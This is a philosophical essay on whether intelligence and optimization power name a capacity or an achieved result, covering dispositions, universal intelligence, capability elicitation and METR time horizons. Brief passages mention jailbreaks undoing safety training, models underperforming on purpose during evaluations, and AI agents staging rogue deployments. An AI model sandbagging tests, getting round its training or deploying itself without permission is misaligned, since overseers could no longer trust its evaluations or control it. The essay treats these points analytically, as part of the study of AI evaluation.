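# Intelligence as a Capacity and Optimization as What a System Does

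## What a system can do and what it does

In artificial intelligence and related philosophy, *intelligence* and *optimization power* are names for whatever lets a system bring about some outcomes and not others, such as a won chess game or a bridge that stays up. Both terms can refer either to what a system is able to do or to what it is doing, and these differ whenever an ability goes unused. A chess engine (a program that picks chess moves) may be strong enough to beat every human player, but it wins no games while it isn't running.

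Whether the idle engine still counts as intelligent becomes a question about measurement once somebody wants to score it. The score must be based either on the games the engine would win if people ran it or on the games it has actually won. A system's *capacity* is what it would achieve across a range of environments if it made full use of its abilities. Its *exerted optimization* is how far it actually moves outcomes up a ranking from worse to better, compared with what we would expect without its efforts.

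Everyday usage leans towards treating intelligence as a capacity. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from reference works, psychologists and AI researchers. All eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts contain the word "ability", "capacity" or "capability". The psychologist Cyril Burt wanted to exclude effort, and wrote that testers should try to rule out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry, and the like". Other definitions emphasise what a person or system does. Robert Sternberg preferred to speak of "successful intelligence", which stresses using one's intelligence to get what one wants in life, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's definition, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", doesn't mention ability. Hans Eysenck used "intelligence" for three things: the biological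 basis of mental ability, the way that basis shows itself in real life (along with everything that influences how it does so), and the score on a test.

### A glass that never breaks

Philosophers use the term *disposition* for a property defined by what a thing would do in certain conditions. The standard example is fragility. A fragile glass would break if somebody struck it. Breaking is the *manifestation* of the disposition, and striking is its *stimulus*, or what McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls the circumstances of manifestation. Such a glass remains fragile even if it sits undamaged in a cupboard for eighty years. It seems, then, that an object need never behave in any particular way to have the dispositions it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) presents this as the main reason philosophers find dispositions mysterious.

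It also makes them hard to test. Watching the glass in the cupboard won't show that it is fragile. Someone has to hit it, hit another glass just like it, or reason from its physical make-up. McKitrick calls the properties that would cause the glass to shatter the *causal basis* of its fragility, and the glass has them whether or not anything ever strikes it.

On the obvious definition, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. This implies that a glass packed in enough foam isn't fragile, because it would survive the blow. Most people still want to call it fragile and say that the foam only blocks, or *masks*, the breaking. Some philosophers disagree. They think the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck and keeps only the more complicated disposition to break when struck without foam. So even with a glass, we have to decide which surroundings to hold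 fixed when asking what it would do.

Abilities are closely related to dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the word for agents and their actions, so a glass has dispositions but no abilities. It also separates *general* from *specific* ability. A trained tennis player with no racquet, miles from a court, has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a racquet and ball and nothing prevents her from serving. *Narrow* abilities depend only on an agent's internal constitution, so two exact duplicates must share them, while *wide* abilities also depend on the agent's surroundings.

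### Outcomes, rankings and bits

Measuring how well a system steers requires three more terms. An *outcome* is one of the ways things can turn out, such as a final chess position. A *preference ordering* ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better. A system can have one without having feelings; a chess engine's ordering only has to rank wins above draws and draws above losses. The *environment* is whatever the system acts on and gets its inputs from.

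A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its various actions, for every input. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the idea with a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed each round and the player keeps them by correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, because one head comes up half the time, while zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. A more elaborate policy keeps a count of the heads and changes its guess if the coins look biased. As long as the tosses look fair, both policies produce the same guesses, so nobody could tell from the record which one the player was following. They differ only in what the player would do if the coins began to look biased. A policy is much like a disposition written out in full, in that it covers inputs that may never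 arrive.

Judging a system's steering also requires a comparison, because a good outcome doesn't show steering if it would have happened anyway. The *baseline* for this comparison is the set of outcomes expected without the system's optimization, each with its probability. It is usually some form of chance. For example, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random.

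Given a ranking and a baseline, one can calculate the probability *p* that chance alone would do at least as well as the system did. Each halving of *p* adds one *bit of optimization*, so the score is log₂(1/*p*). The system gets one bit if chance would do at least as well half the time, two bits if a quarter of the time, and about 20 bits if one time in a million.

The words "at least as well" are needed because improbability alone would score a jumble of letters and a sonnet equally. If a monkey is typing, any particular jumble is exactly as improbable as any particular sonnet of the same length. The measure instead adds up the probability of every outcome that ranks as high or higher, which for the jumble includes nearly every other jumble.

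### A robot and a shelf

A shelf holds ten books, each either the right way up or upside down, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements. If the arrangement is left to chance, all of them are equally likely. The owner has ranked the arrangements from worst to best by personal preference, with no ties, and has bought a robot to arrange the shelf.

When the robot makes full use of its abilities, it reaches the best arrangement. A random choice would do as well once in 1,024 times, so the robot has exerted 10 bits of optimization. On another day the same robot considers only a few arrangements before stopping, and leaves the shelf in the 256th best. Since 256 of the 1,024 arrangements are at least that good, a random choice would do as well one time in four, and the robot has exerted 2 bits. The result is better than three quarters of all the arrangements, but it is 8 bits short of what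 the robot can achieve.

Between those two days nothing about the robot's abilities has changed. What it would achieve at full effort is the best arrangement, on the lazy day as on the busy one, and so its capacity with respect to this shelf is 10 bits both times. (Capacity proper covers a range of environments, and one shelf is only one of them.)

Now the owner switches the robot off, so the shelf stays in its random arrangement. Is the robot's capacity still 10 bits?

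Whether the robot has the ability while it is switched off depends on what pressing the switch does. Pressing it may be like striking the glass, the ordinary stimulus for something the robot was already ready to do, or it may be more like pulling away the foam. Or perhaps a machine without power is so far from arranging anything that pressing the switch gives it a new ability. The tennis player's case does not settle the question, because she could walk to a court, while the robot cannot press its own switch.

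### How one term came to cover both

Much of the present vocabulary goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who published a long series of essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. His *Optimization* (2008) starts with a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange the car's atoms would make a vehicle, and even fewer would make one as good as the Corolla, so whatever produced it must have hit a very small target. Yudkowsky proposed measuring the power of "a mind or mindlike process" by the smallness of the targets it hits, in bits: "An optimizer that exerts 20 bits of power can hit a target" of one in a million.

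That sentence is already ambiguous, because *exerts* describes what an optimizer does and *can hit* describes what it is able to do. The essay uses both senses throughout. Its recipe for the measure starts from an observed outcome, but when Yudkowsky discusses danger, he considers an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future, which he says could do little harm and little good.

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the topic on 27 October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. Read literally, this measures what a system achieved, so the shelf robot gets 10 bits on its busy day and 2 on its lazy one. A reader objected that wealth and power also let people bring about unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with "some number of bits of raw optimization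 power", and promised more the following day.

The following day, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. "Efficient" means dividing by the resources a system uses, a step that a later LessWrong rerun of the post highlights in its summary. "Cross-domain" changes what is being described more than "efficient" does. One arrangement of one shelf cannot be cross-domain. Calling a system cross-domain says how it would do on many kinds of problem, including some that nobody has yet given it, which reads like a description of a standing ability. Within two days, the discussion had moved from the outcome a system achieved to something it could have while achieving nothing in particular, and the word "optimization" was used in describing both.

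Five years later, the term "optimization power", which Yudkowsky had introduced with a method for scoring outcomes, was also used for an ability. In *What is Intelligence?*, written in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, Luke Muehlhauser adopted the sentence Legg and Hutter had used to sum up their collection: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Muehlhauser called this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence.

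Even so, Muehlhauser's reasons for liking the definition concerned performance. It tied intelligence to something people could measure from outside, and left open whether a system got its results by brute calculation, consciousness or some other way. He then imagined two agents with roughly equal ability to optimize the world, one of which needed far more resources, and so reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization power divided by resources used. In a footnote, he suggested making the idea more exact by measuring a system's optimization power over a standard spread of preferences and environments, which is much broader than scoring a single outcome.

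For many purposes, using the two senses interchangeably does no harm. Two chess engines running at full power will usually rank the same whether they are compared by what they can do or by what they do. The distinction starts to matter with the lazy robot and the switched-off one.

### Three answers

One answer is that intelligence and optimization power both name a capacity. The lazy robot then scores 10 bits, the same as the busy one, and its poor performance that afternoon doesn't change the score. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) gives a version of this answer in philosophers' terms, defining intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. It uses "disposition" in preference to "capacity", but the view belongs here because an object can sit in a cupboard for eighty years without manifesting a disposition it has.

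Others hold that the terms refer to the steering a system actually does. On this reading, the lazy robot has 2 bits of optimization power even if it could have achieved 10, and a robot that is switched off is not optimizing at all.

One can also report both, with one number for what the robot could do and another for how much of that it used. Everitt and colleagues do this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's use of its capabilities in pursuit of a given goal, and they found that models often don't make full use of them. Most of the models they tested could estimate the height of a block reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task.

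The choice affects how we judge danger, because what an AI system could do and what it would try to do are different reasons for worry. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accordingly sorts the evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) into means, motive and opportunity. It judged that the AI agents working inside leading AI companies in early 2026 plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Because that reassurance rests on a lack of means, it weakens as capabilities grow.

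## The view that intelligence is a capacity

A mathematician is still good at mathematics while she is asleep. People who hold that intelligence is a capacity want to say that a chess engine likewise keeps its skill between games. The classic defence of this way of talking is the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which compares skills with the brittleness of glass.

Ryle argued against the idea that an intelligent act consists of two events, private thinking and then the movement it guides. People can think stupidly, so if thinking beforehand made an act intelligent, that thinking would have to be intelligent too. It would then need earlier thinking to guide it, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that an act is intelligent because of the skill of the person acting, and a skill isn't an event.

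One of Ryle's examples is a soldier who hits the bull's-eye, perhaps by luck. A good marksman would hit the target again, or come close, even if the wind got up or the target moved, but a lucky one might not. A single result, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of skill. Unlike brittleness, marksmanship also shows in many ways, such as how the soldier controls his breathing and what he tells a beginner about the wind.

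Ryle distinguished what people can do from what they tend to do. Anyone who tends to cheat at cards is able to cheat, but many people who could cheat never do. On the capacity view, "intelligent" describes an ability rather than a tendency.

### Four marks of a disposition

In *Extended Intelligence*, David Barack and Andrew Jaegle apply a dispositional account to machines as well as people. They borrow four rules of thumb from McKitrick for recognising a disposition. A disposition has a typical manifestation, as fragility has breaking, and only certain circumstances trigger it. It is usually true that a thing with the disposition would show that manifestation in those circumstances. People can also refer to the property with a phrase like "the disposition to break when struck".

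Intelligence meets all four criteria. An intelligent agent typically performs tasks successfully, and it does so when it is motivated and conditions allow success. We expect that it would succeed if it were motivated, and "the disposition to perform tasks successfully" is a fair paraphrase of "intelligence".

On this view, motivation is one of the circumstances that trigger a capacity, like having a racquet in one's hand. An unmotivated agent is therefore like a fragile glass that nobody has struck, and the robot that left its bookshelf in the 256th-best arrangement is no less intelligent for its laziness. This gives a philosophical basis for Cyril Burt's wish that testers should discount a child's zeal.

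The checklist shows that we use "intelligent" much as we use "fragile", but not that we are right to. Barack and Jaegle offer it as a first motivation for the view, not as a proof. They also argue by elimination. Intelligence can't be a mechanism, they say, because people with very different brains may be equally intelligent, and so may a human and an animal at a particular task. They are wary of the word "capacity" if it implies a high standard of success, because someone who makes bad pancakes might then lack the capacity to make pancakes. A disposition can be a poor one, though there is still a minimum, since a rock doesn't play tennis at all. The worry about a high standard disappears if capacity comes in amounts, as bits do.

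The paper's main thesis is that the disposition to perform a task belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. Similarly, a battery, a wire and a socket connected in a circuit would light any bulb screwed into the socket, but no one or two of them would do it without the rest. Barack and Jaegle include the context because an agent's performance generally won't carry over to a different one. They conclude that intelligence is specific to contexts and tasks, and that no common scale can rank different agents.

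Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject the common scale, though they treat intelligence as the agent's own capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. A language model on a server in the desert with no power supply will achieve nothing, just as humans would fail at nearly everything in interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think holding this against the model would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the sea. But there are so many possible goals and environments, and the ways of weighting them are so arbitrary, that for any formula giving a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible one will give a very different number.

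The circuit doesn't quite establish that the disposition belongs only to the whole. A battery can't light a bulb on its own, but Barack and Jaegle themselves say it would still drive current through an attached wire, and that is a fact about the battery. Similarly, a chess engine keeps its program when it is copied to another computer. The circuit does show that nobody can say how large a capacity is without saying which surroundings count. The best-known formal measure of machine intelligence deals with this by counting a vast range of surroundings.

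### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence about an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments" into a formula. They call the result *universal intelligence* and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E

The letter π stands for the agent, which the formula treats purely as a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

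An environment, μ, is also a rule. Given everything that has happened so far, it fixes the probabilities of the agent's next observation and next *reward*, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Because the environment supplies the reward, it also sets the goal, such as winning at chess or guessing coin tosses.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy would collect in that environment, averaged over chance. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

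K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because hardly any such string has a program much shorter than itself.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count for more. E is the set of all environments that meet the limit on reward and have computable probabilities.

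There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers, but gives 58 as the next.

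If only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that collected the full reward in the 10-bit environment and none in the others would score 1/1,024. A mediocre learner that collected half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and none in the third would score 3/16, 192 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one.

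The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly. The measure is only "asymptotically computable" (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*), so building a practical test from it isn't straightforward.

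Some people who like the rest of the approach object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in decision making across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. The choice of weights strongly affects how systems compare. If the 10-bit environment had a weight of 1/2 and the others had 1/4 each, the specialist would beat the learner by two to one.

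### A policy that could win but never tries

Whichever weights one chooses, the score depends on the reward the policy would collect across environments, most of which it will never encounter, and not on what has happened to the agent. Legg and Hutter also exclude luck, which they illustrate with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and the questioner moves on to the next. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player has learned to say yes. In the thirteenth round, without warning, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes. A player who failed to notice the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, because intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows.

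Their measure doesn't make the same allowance for effort. It takes into account how the agent would do in different environments, but not how it would do if it tried harder. The policy π describes what the agent will actually do after each possible history, including any slacking off. A program could work out the best action in every game, then throw the answer away and act at random. It would score the same as a random player in every environment, so its universal intelligence would be exactly the same as that of a program that acts at random because it can't work out anything.

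Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their approach leaves out an agent that might be intelligent in some abstract sense but has no goal, or doesn't want to use its intelligence to affect its environment. They write that such intelligence would be unobservable and "more importantly, of no practical consequence". The concrete kind of intelligence that interests them requires the agent to actively pursue an objective.

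That dismissal seems too quick for software. An engineer could read the code of the program that discards its answers and find the calculation. The engineer could also delete the line that does the discarding, and the practical consequences would begin that afternoon. So universal intelligence matches capacity, in the sense of what a system would achieve at full effort, only for agents that already pursue reward as well as they can. (Even a policy of doing nothing can collect something, since some environments pay out regardless.)

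One way to fix this is to score the best policy that the machine *could* follow. This works only once we specify what counts as a policy it could follow, because a laptop could follow almost any policy if somebody installed the right program.

### What counts as trying

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt an old analysis of human ability, on which you can do something if and only if you would do it if you tried. They propose that an AI model has a capability just when it "would reliably succeed" if it tried.

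A simpler definition leaves out trying and says that a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably gets the task right. This is too permissive, as Harding and Sharadin show with an imaginary man called Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The definition sensibly requires reliability, since one correct answer might be luck. It also allows that Kevin may do badly in a dim room and still know the difference, since he could do well in good light. But Kevin might have memorised which of these vases are fakes, or he might be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. In either case, he would get every answer right without being able to detect a forgery.

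Language models use both crude rules and memorisation to answer test questions. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from three crude rules, such as answering yes when the sentences had enough words in common. When researchers wrote examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. Another team found that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

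Correct answers count as evidence only if the model got them by doing the task. A person doing the task is trying to do it, but it is unclear what would count as trying in a language model. Harding and Sharadin propose counting a model as trying to do something when its output is best explained as directed at doing it. They suggest checking this by altering the input. The output should change if the alteration matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't.

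If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 because it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and should stay at 57 when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model will probably give the right answer, but it will give the same answer for 24 + 34. Its success is then no evidence that it can add, because it was following the instruction. A model may also count as trying to add and still fail, for example if it consistently omits the carry.

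To find out whether a model has a capability, an evaluator following this analysis asks it many questions under several sets of conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking each word from the model's probabilities. The evaluator then discards the answers that fail the test for trying. If the remaining answers are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

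This deals with laziness in two ways. First, if the shelf robot leaves without touching a book, the evaluator ignores that day. Second, the robot needs to succeed reliably in only one set of conditions. If it makes a half-hearted attempt and leaves the 256th-best arrangement, it has tried and failed to find the best one, but its success on its busy day is enough to show that it can. The evaluator would judge it unable to arrange the shelf only if no conditions could overcome its laziness.

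The analysis also gives a clear account of what safety training does. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's preferences between possible answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and the models then produce hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin think this training leaves most capabilities intact and changes how often a model tries to use them. It makes few changes to the model compared with earlier training, and a little further training undoes it. *Jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around the training, also bring the behaviour back. Like foam around a glass, a filter that blocks harmful outputs leaves the model's ability intact, although the model and filter together lack that ability.

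Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a difficult case. If the training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. We would probably say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest a possible amendment, taken from work on human abilities, which requires that some action "practically available" to the model would lead to the result. For a model that only produces text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to output words that perform it. This solves the puzzle but weakens the capacity view somewhat, because the definition of what a model *can* do now includes a measure of what it is *likely* to do, and Ryle wanted to keep the two distinct.

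### What a system could learn

Changing a model's prompt does not change the model itself, but some definitions of intelligence depend on what a system could become. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist H. Woodrow, who defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns and adapts quickly, but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid.

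Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, observe that we usually judge animals, including humans, on what they could become, and propose judging machines the same way. A *potential ability* in this sense is one the system may not have yet, and its size depends on how likely the system is to acquire it and how quickly.

An evaluator who wants to know how well a language model plays chess could mean its performance on one test, its present capacity, or its potential, and these can differ for the same model at the same time. The model might lose nearly every game when the prompt asks only for its next move, which is its performance on that test. It might play respectably if the prompt set out the whole position and gave it room to reason, which would tell us more about its present capacity. It might also have the potential to beat most club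 players after a week of training on recorded games.

The line between bringing out an ability and teaching it isn't sharp. Further training of a finished model, known as *fine-tuning*, changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a different model, but they say that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability was to bring out. By this measure, a model that needs a minute of extra training to play good chess is close to having the ability already, but a model that needs a year of training is not.

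One objection to counting potential as intelligence is that it makes every computer a genius. An ordinary computer with enough memory is a *universal machine*, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can run. If some program would make a computer a brilliant physicist, then any such computer has the potential to be one. Hernández-Orallo (2017) asks in *Cognitive Development and Potential* whether a universal machine, properly educated, could acquire any ability "if we ignore speed".

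The reply is that speed and likelihood matter too. A child growing up among people who talk will almost certainly learn to talk within a few years, but a laptop with nothing installed, left among the same people, will not. Legg and Hutter point out that, given long enough, a system could solve a hard problem by trying an enormous number of solutions, which might not take much intelligence. Hernández-Orallo cites the psychologist Charles Spearman's remark that G, the general factor in intelligence, might be better thought of as power (energy divided by time) than as energy.

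This answers the objection, but it means that potential has no fixed size either. Somebody has to choose a time limit and specify what the system will encounter while it learns. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe stress that potential depends on the environment. For example, a laptop has much better prospects in physics if the limit is ten years and its environment includes a team of programmers.

### Successes, failures and the lower bound

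A second objection applies to present capacity as much as to potential. Evaluators observe only a system's performances, not its capacities. If the system fails, someone who believes it has the capacity can always say that the conditions were wrong, so it is unclear what evidence could show that they are mistaken.

Evaluators respond by trying to improve the conditions. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training or computing time they use to bring out a model's best performance. It can make a large difference. Prompts that include worked examples or lead the model to reason step by step improve results on so many tasks that evaluators now use them routinely. Harding and Sharadin also cite a case in which researchers raised the same model's scores on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles by changing how they divided the input into *tokens*, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

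Because of this, we can learn more about a model's ability from its successes than from its failures. A model that succeeds reliably has the ability, provided it hasn't memorised the answers or reached them in some other irrelevant way. If it fails, we know only that these particular conditions didn't bring the ability out. The best performance anyone has obtained is therefore a *lower bound* on the model's capacity. Better elicitation can raise the bound, and only the discovery that some of the successes weren't genuine can lower it.

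Harding and Sharadin conclude that comparing two models on the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may suit one of them much better than the other. They would test each model under the conditions in which it does best. The requirement that the model must be trying prevents evaluators from taking this too far, for example by including the answer in the prompt.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply similar reasoning to the mistakes that make AI look foolish. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no human would do, and critics take such errors as proof that the system isn't intelligent. But humans fall for optical illusions, and we don't usually conclude that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a high score on an IQ test shows that a system is good at IQ tests, but can't support conclusions about its general abilities.

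A test can suppress the capacity it is meant to measure. *Extended Intelligence* describes a wire that would conduct electricity, except that connecting it to a battery causes a short circuit and makes it go dead. Philosophers call such an arrangement a *fink*. A student who knows the subject but panics at the sight of an exam paper is in a similar position. AI models may also underperform on purpose, and if that is a realistic possibility, a low score is even weaker evidence that a model lacks the capacity.

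This makes it hard to refute the claim that a system has a hidden capacity. The bookshelf task has a ceiling, because no robot can do better than the best of the 1,024 arrangements. Most tasks that people care about have no known ceiling, and failing to get a higher score doesn't establish one. Repeated failures are still evidence. If several skilled teams use different methods and increasingly large budgets, and the scores stop rising, a large hidden capacity becomes steadily less plausible, much as a hundred misses in good light would persuade us that Ryle's soldier had been lucky.

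### Time horizons

The *time horizon* is probably the most widely quoted figure for what AI models can do. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how METR produces it. Researchers first record how long human experts take to complete various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of completing a task depends on that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. At the 50% level, a ten-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people about ten hours, not that it can work for ten hours.

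METR's original chart showed that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

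The time horizon, which people use as a measure of capacity, is a record of performance on a particular set of tasks, against particular human testers. Some of its uncertainty comes from the human times. METR takes the human time for a task to be the average over successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures with other assumptions. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is much more secure than any single horizon. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that might also affect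 the trend.

The kind of task makes a bigger difference. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, estimated from the models' general benchmark scores, with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for work at Google.

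Someone who thinks of intelligence as a capacity can explain this gap by the conditions of real work, where vague instructions and missing background may leave models' abilities unused. Naam concludes from the gap that the benchmarks overstate what models can do. The comparison can't settle which of them is right, because the two sets of figures differ in both tasks and conditions. But it does limit what we can infer from a time horizon. Successes on tasks with checkable answers put a lower bound on how well models can do tasks of that kind, but not on how well they could choose a new direction for research, where nobody can check the answer automatically and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

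## The view that optimization is what is achieved

Someone who counts only results can measure optimization without settling whether a system has hidden abilities. If the shelf robot leaves the shelf in the 256th-best arrangement, its owner can score that result by looking at the shelf. The owner doesn't have to find the best way to prompt the robot or decide how many failures would show that it can't do better.

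A system's results are also what affect everyone else. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines someone insisting that an AI is mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent". He replies that if the AI then hacks into the internet, builds molecular machines and wipes out humanity, "you are still dead", whether or not you call it intelligent.

If we judge optimization by its results, we also don't have to say whose ability produced them. A nuclear power plant, for example, takes many crews of engineers, an economy and a history of science. Yudkowsky preferred the phrase "optimization process" to "optimizer" partly for this reason, and partly to include natural selection. People may never agree on whether an economy has abilities, but they can still ask how likely a working power plant would be if nothing had been steering towards one.

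### Scoring an outcome

Yudkowsky's measure is the count of bits that scored the shelf robot. For an outcome x, the formula is:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y that ranks at least as high as x

OP stands for optimization power, and p(y) is the baseline probability of y. The minus sign is there because the logarithm of a fraction is negative. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system gets the second best, the sum is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits.

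Scores for separate jobs can be added because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose the robot arranges two shelves and reaches the best arrangement on both. A random arrangement would do as well on one shelf once in 1,024 tries, and on both about once in a million. Multiplying the probabilities adds the bits, so the robot scores 10 for each shelf and 20 in total.

When an action may lead to any of several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) scores it by averaging OP(x) over those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the action. An action with an even chance of bringing about the best of eight outcomes (3 bits) or the second best (2 bits) scores 2.5 bits.

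A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a machine that solves the same puzzle twice scores twice the bits without being any stronger, so the score should be averaged over attempts. Luck can still distort the average. Suppose a machine leaves a puzzle in its second-best state twice, for 2 bits each time, and in its best state once, for 3 bits. The average is 2⅓ bits. If the machine would normally reach the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, these runs were unusually unlucky and the average badly underestimates its power. The commenter proposed calling the score of an actual run "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the expected score.

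The expected score depends partly on outcomes that didn't happen, so it isn't purely a measure of achievement. It still doesn't measure capacity. A robot that could reach the best arrangement but always stops at the 256th-best has an expected score of 2 bits.

### Whose preferences, and compared with what

People who measure optimization by its results have to guess at a system's preferences, though not at its unused abilities. If thirty coin tosses produce a random-looking string, someone could say that a mind wanted exactly that string and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that almost any behaviour will look like optimization unless we limit which preferences we consider.

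Yudkowsky answers that a claim about what a system wants must help us predict what it will do. His example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) is a lottery that "wanted" six particular numbers to win on a particular day. Stating that preference takes as many words as stating the result, and it doesn't help us predict next week's draw. The claim that a chess engine prefers winning is short and lets us predict the result of game after game.

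The baseline needs a similar defence. Yudkowsky describes the score as how much the outcome would surprise you if you believed no optimizer was around, and he therefore treats it as evidence of one. One reader compared this to a well-known mistake in statistics. If every optimizer in the neighbourhood would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 times. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that the measure merely restates how one would infer anything from evidence and can't be used to track the pace of AI development.

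It is also odd for a measure of optimization to depend on surprise. If you know exactly how a robot works, nothing it does will surprise you, but it is still tidying the room. An exchange in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with this by comparing what happens with and without the robot, instead of comparing two states of mind. Suppose the chance that a room would be tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048. If the room ends up tidy with the robot in it, the robot scores 11 bits. Learning more about the robot doesn't change that figure. One could estimate it by repeatedly setting up the same messy room and recording what happens with and without the robot.

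I think this is the best way to read the measure, and it answers the surprise objection. But it makes the score depend on the room. If a cleaner would have tidied the room half the time anyway, the same robot doing the same work scores 1 bit.

### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

A ranking orders outcomes from worst to best but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and an action's *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) sets out what a measure of optimization that uses utilities, rather than only a ranking, should satisfy.

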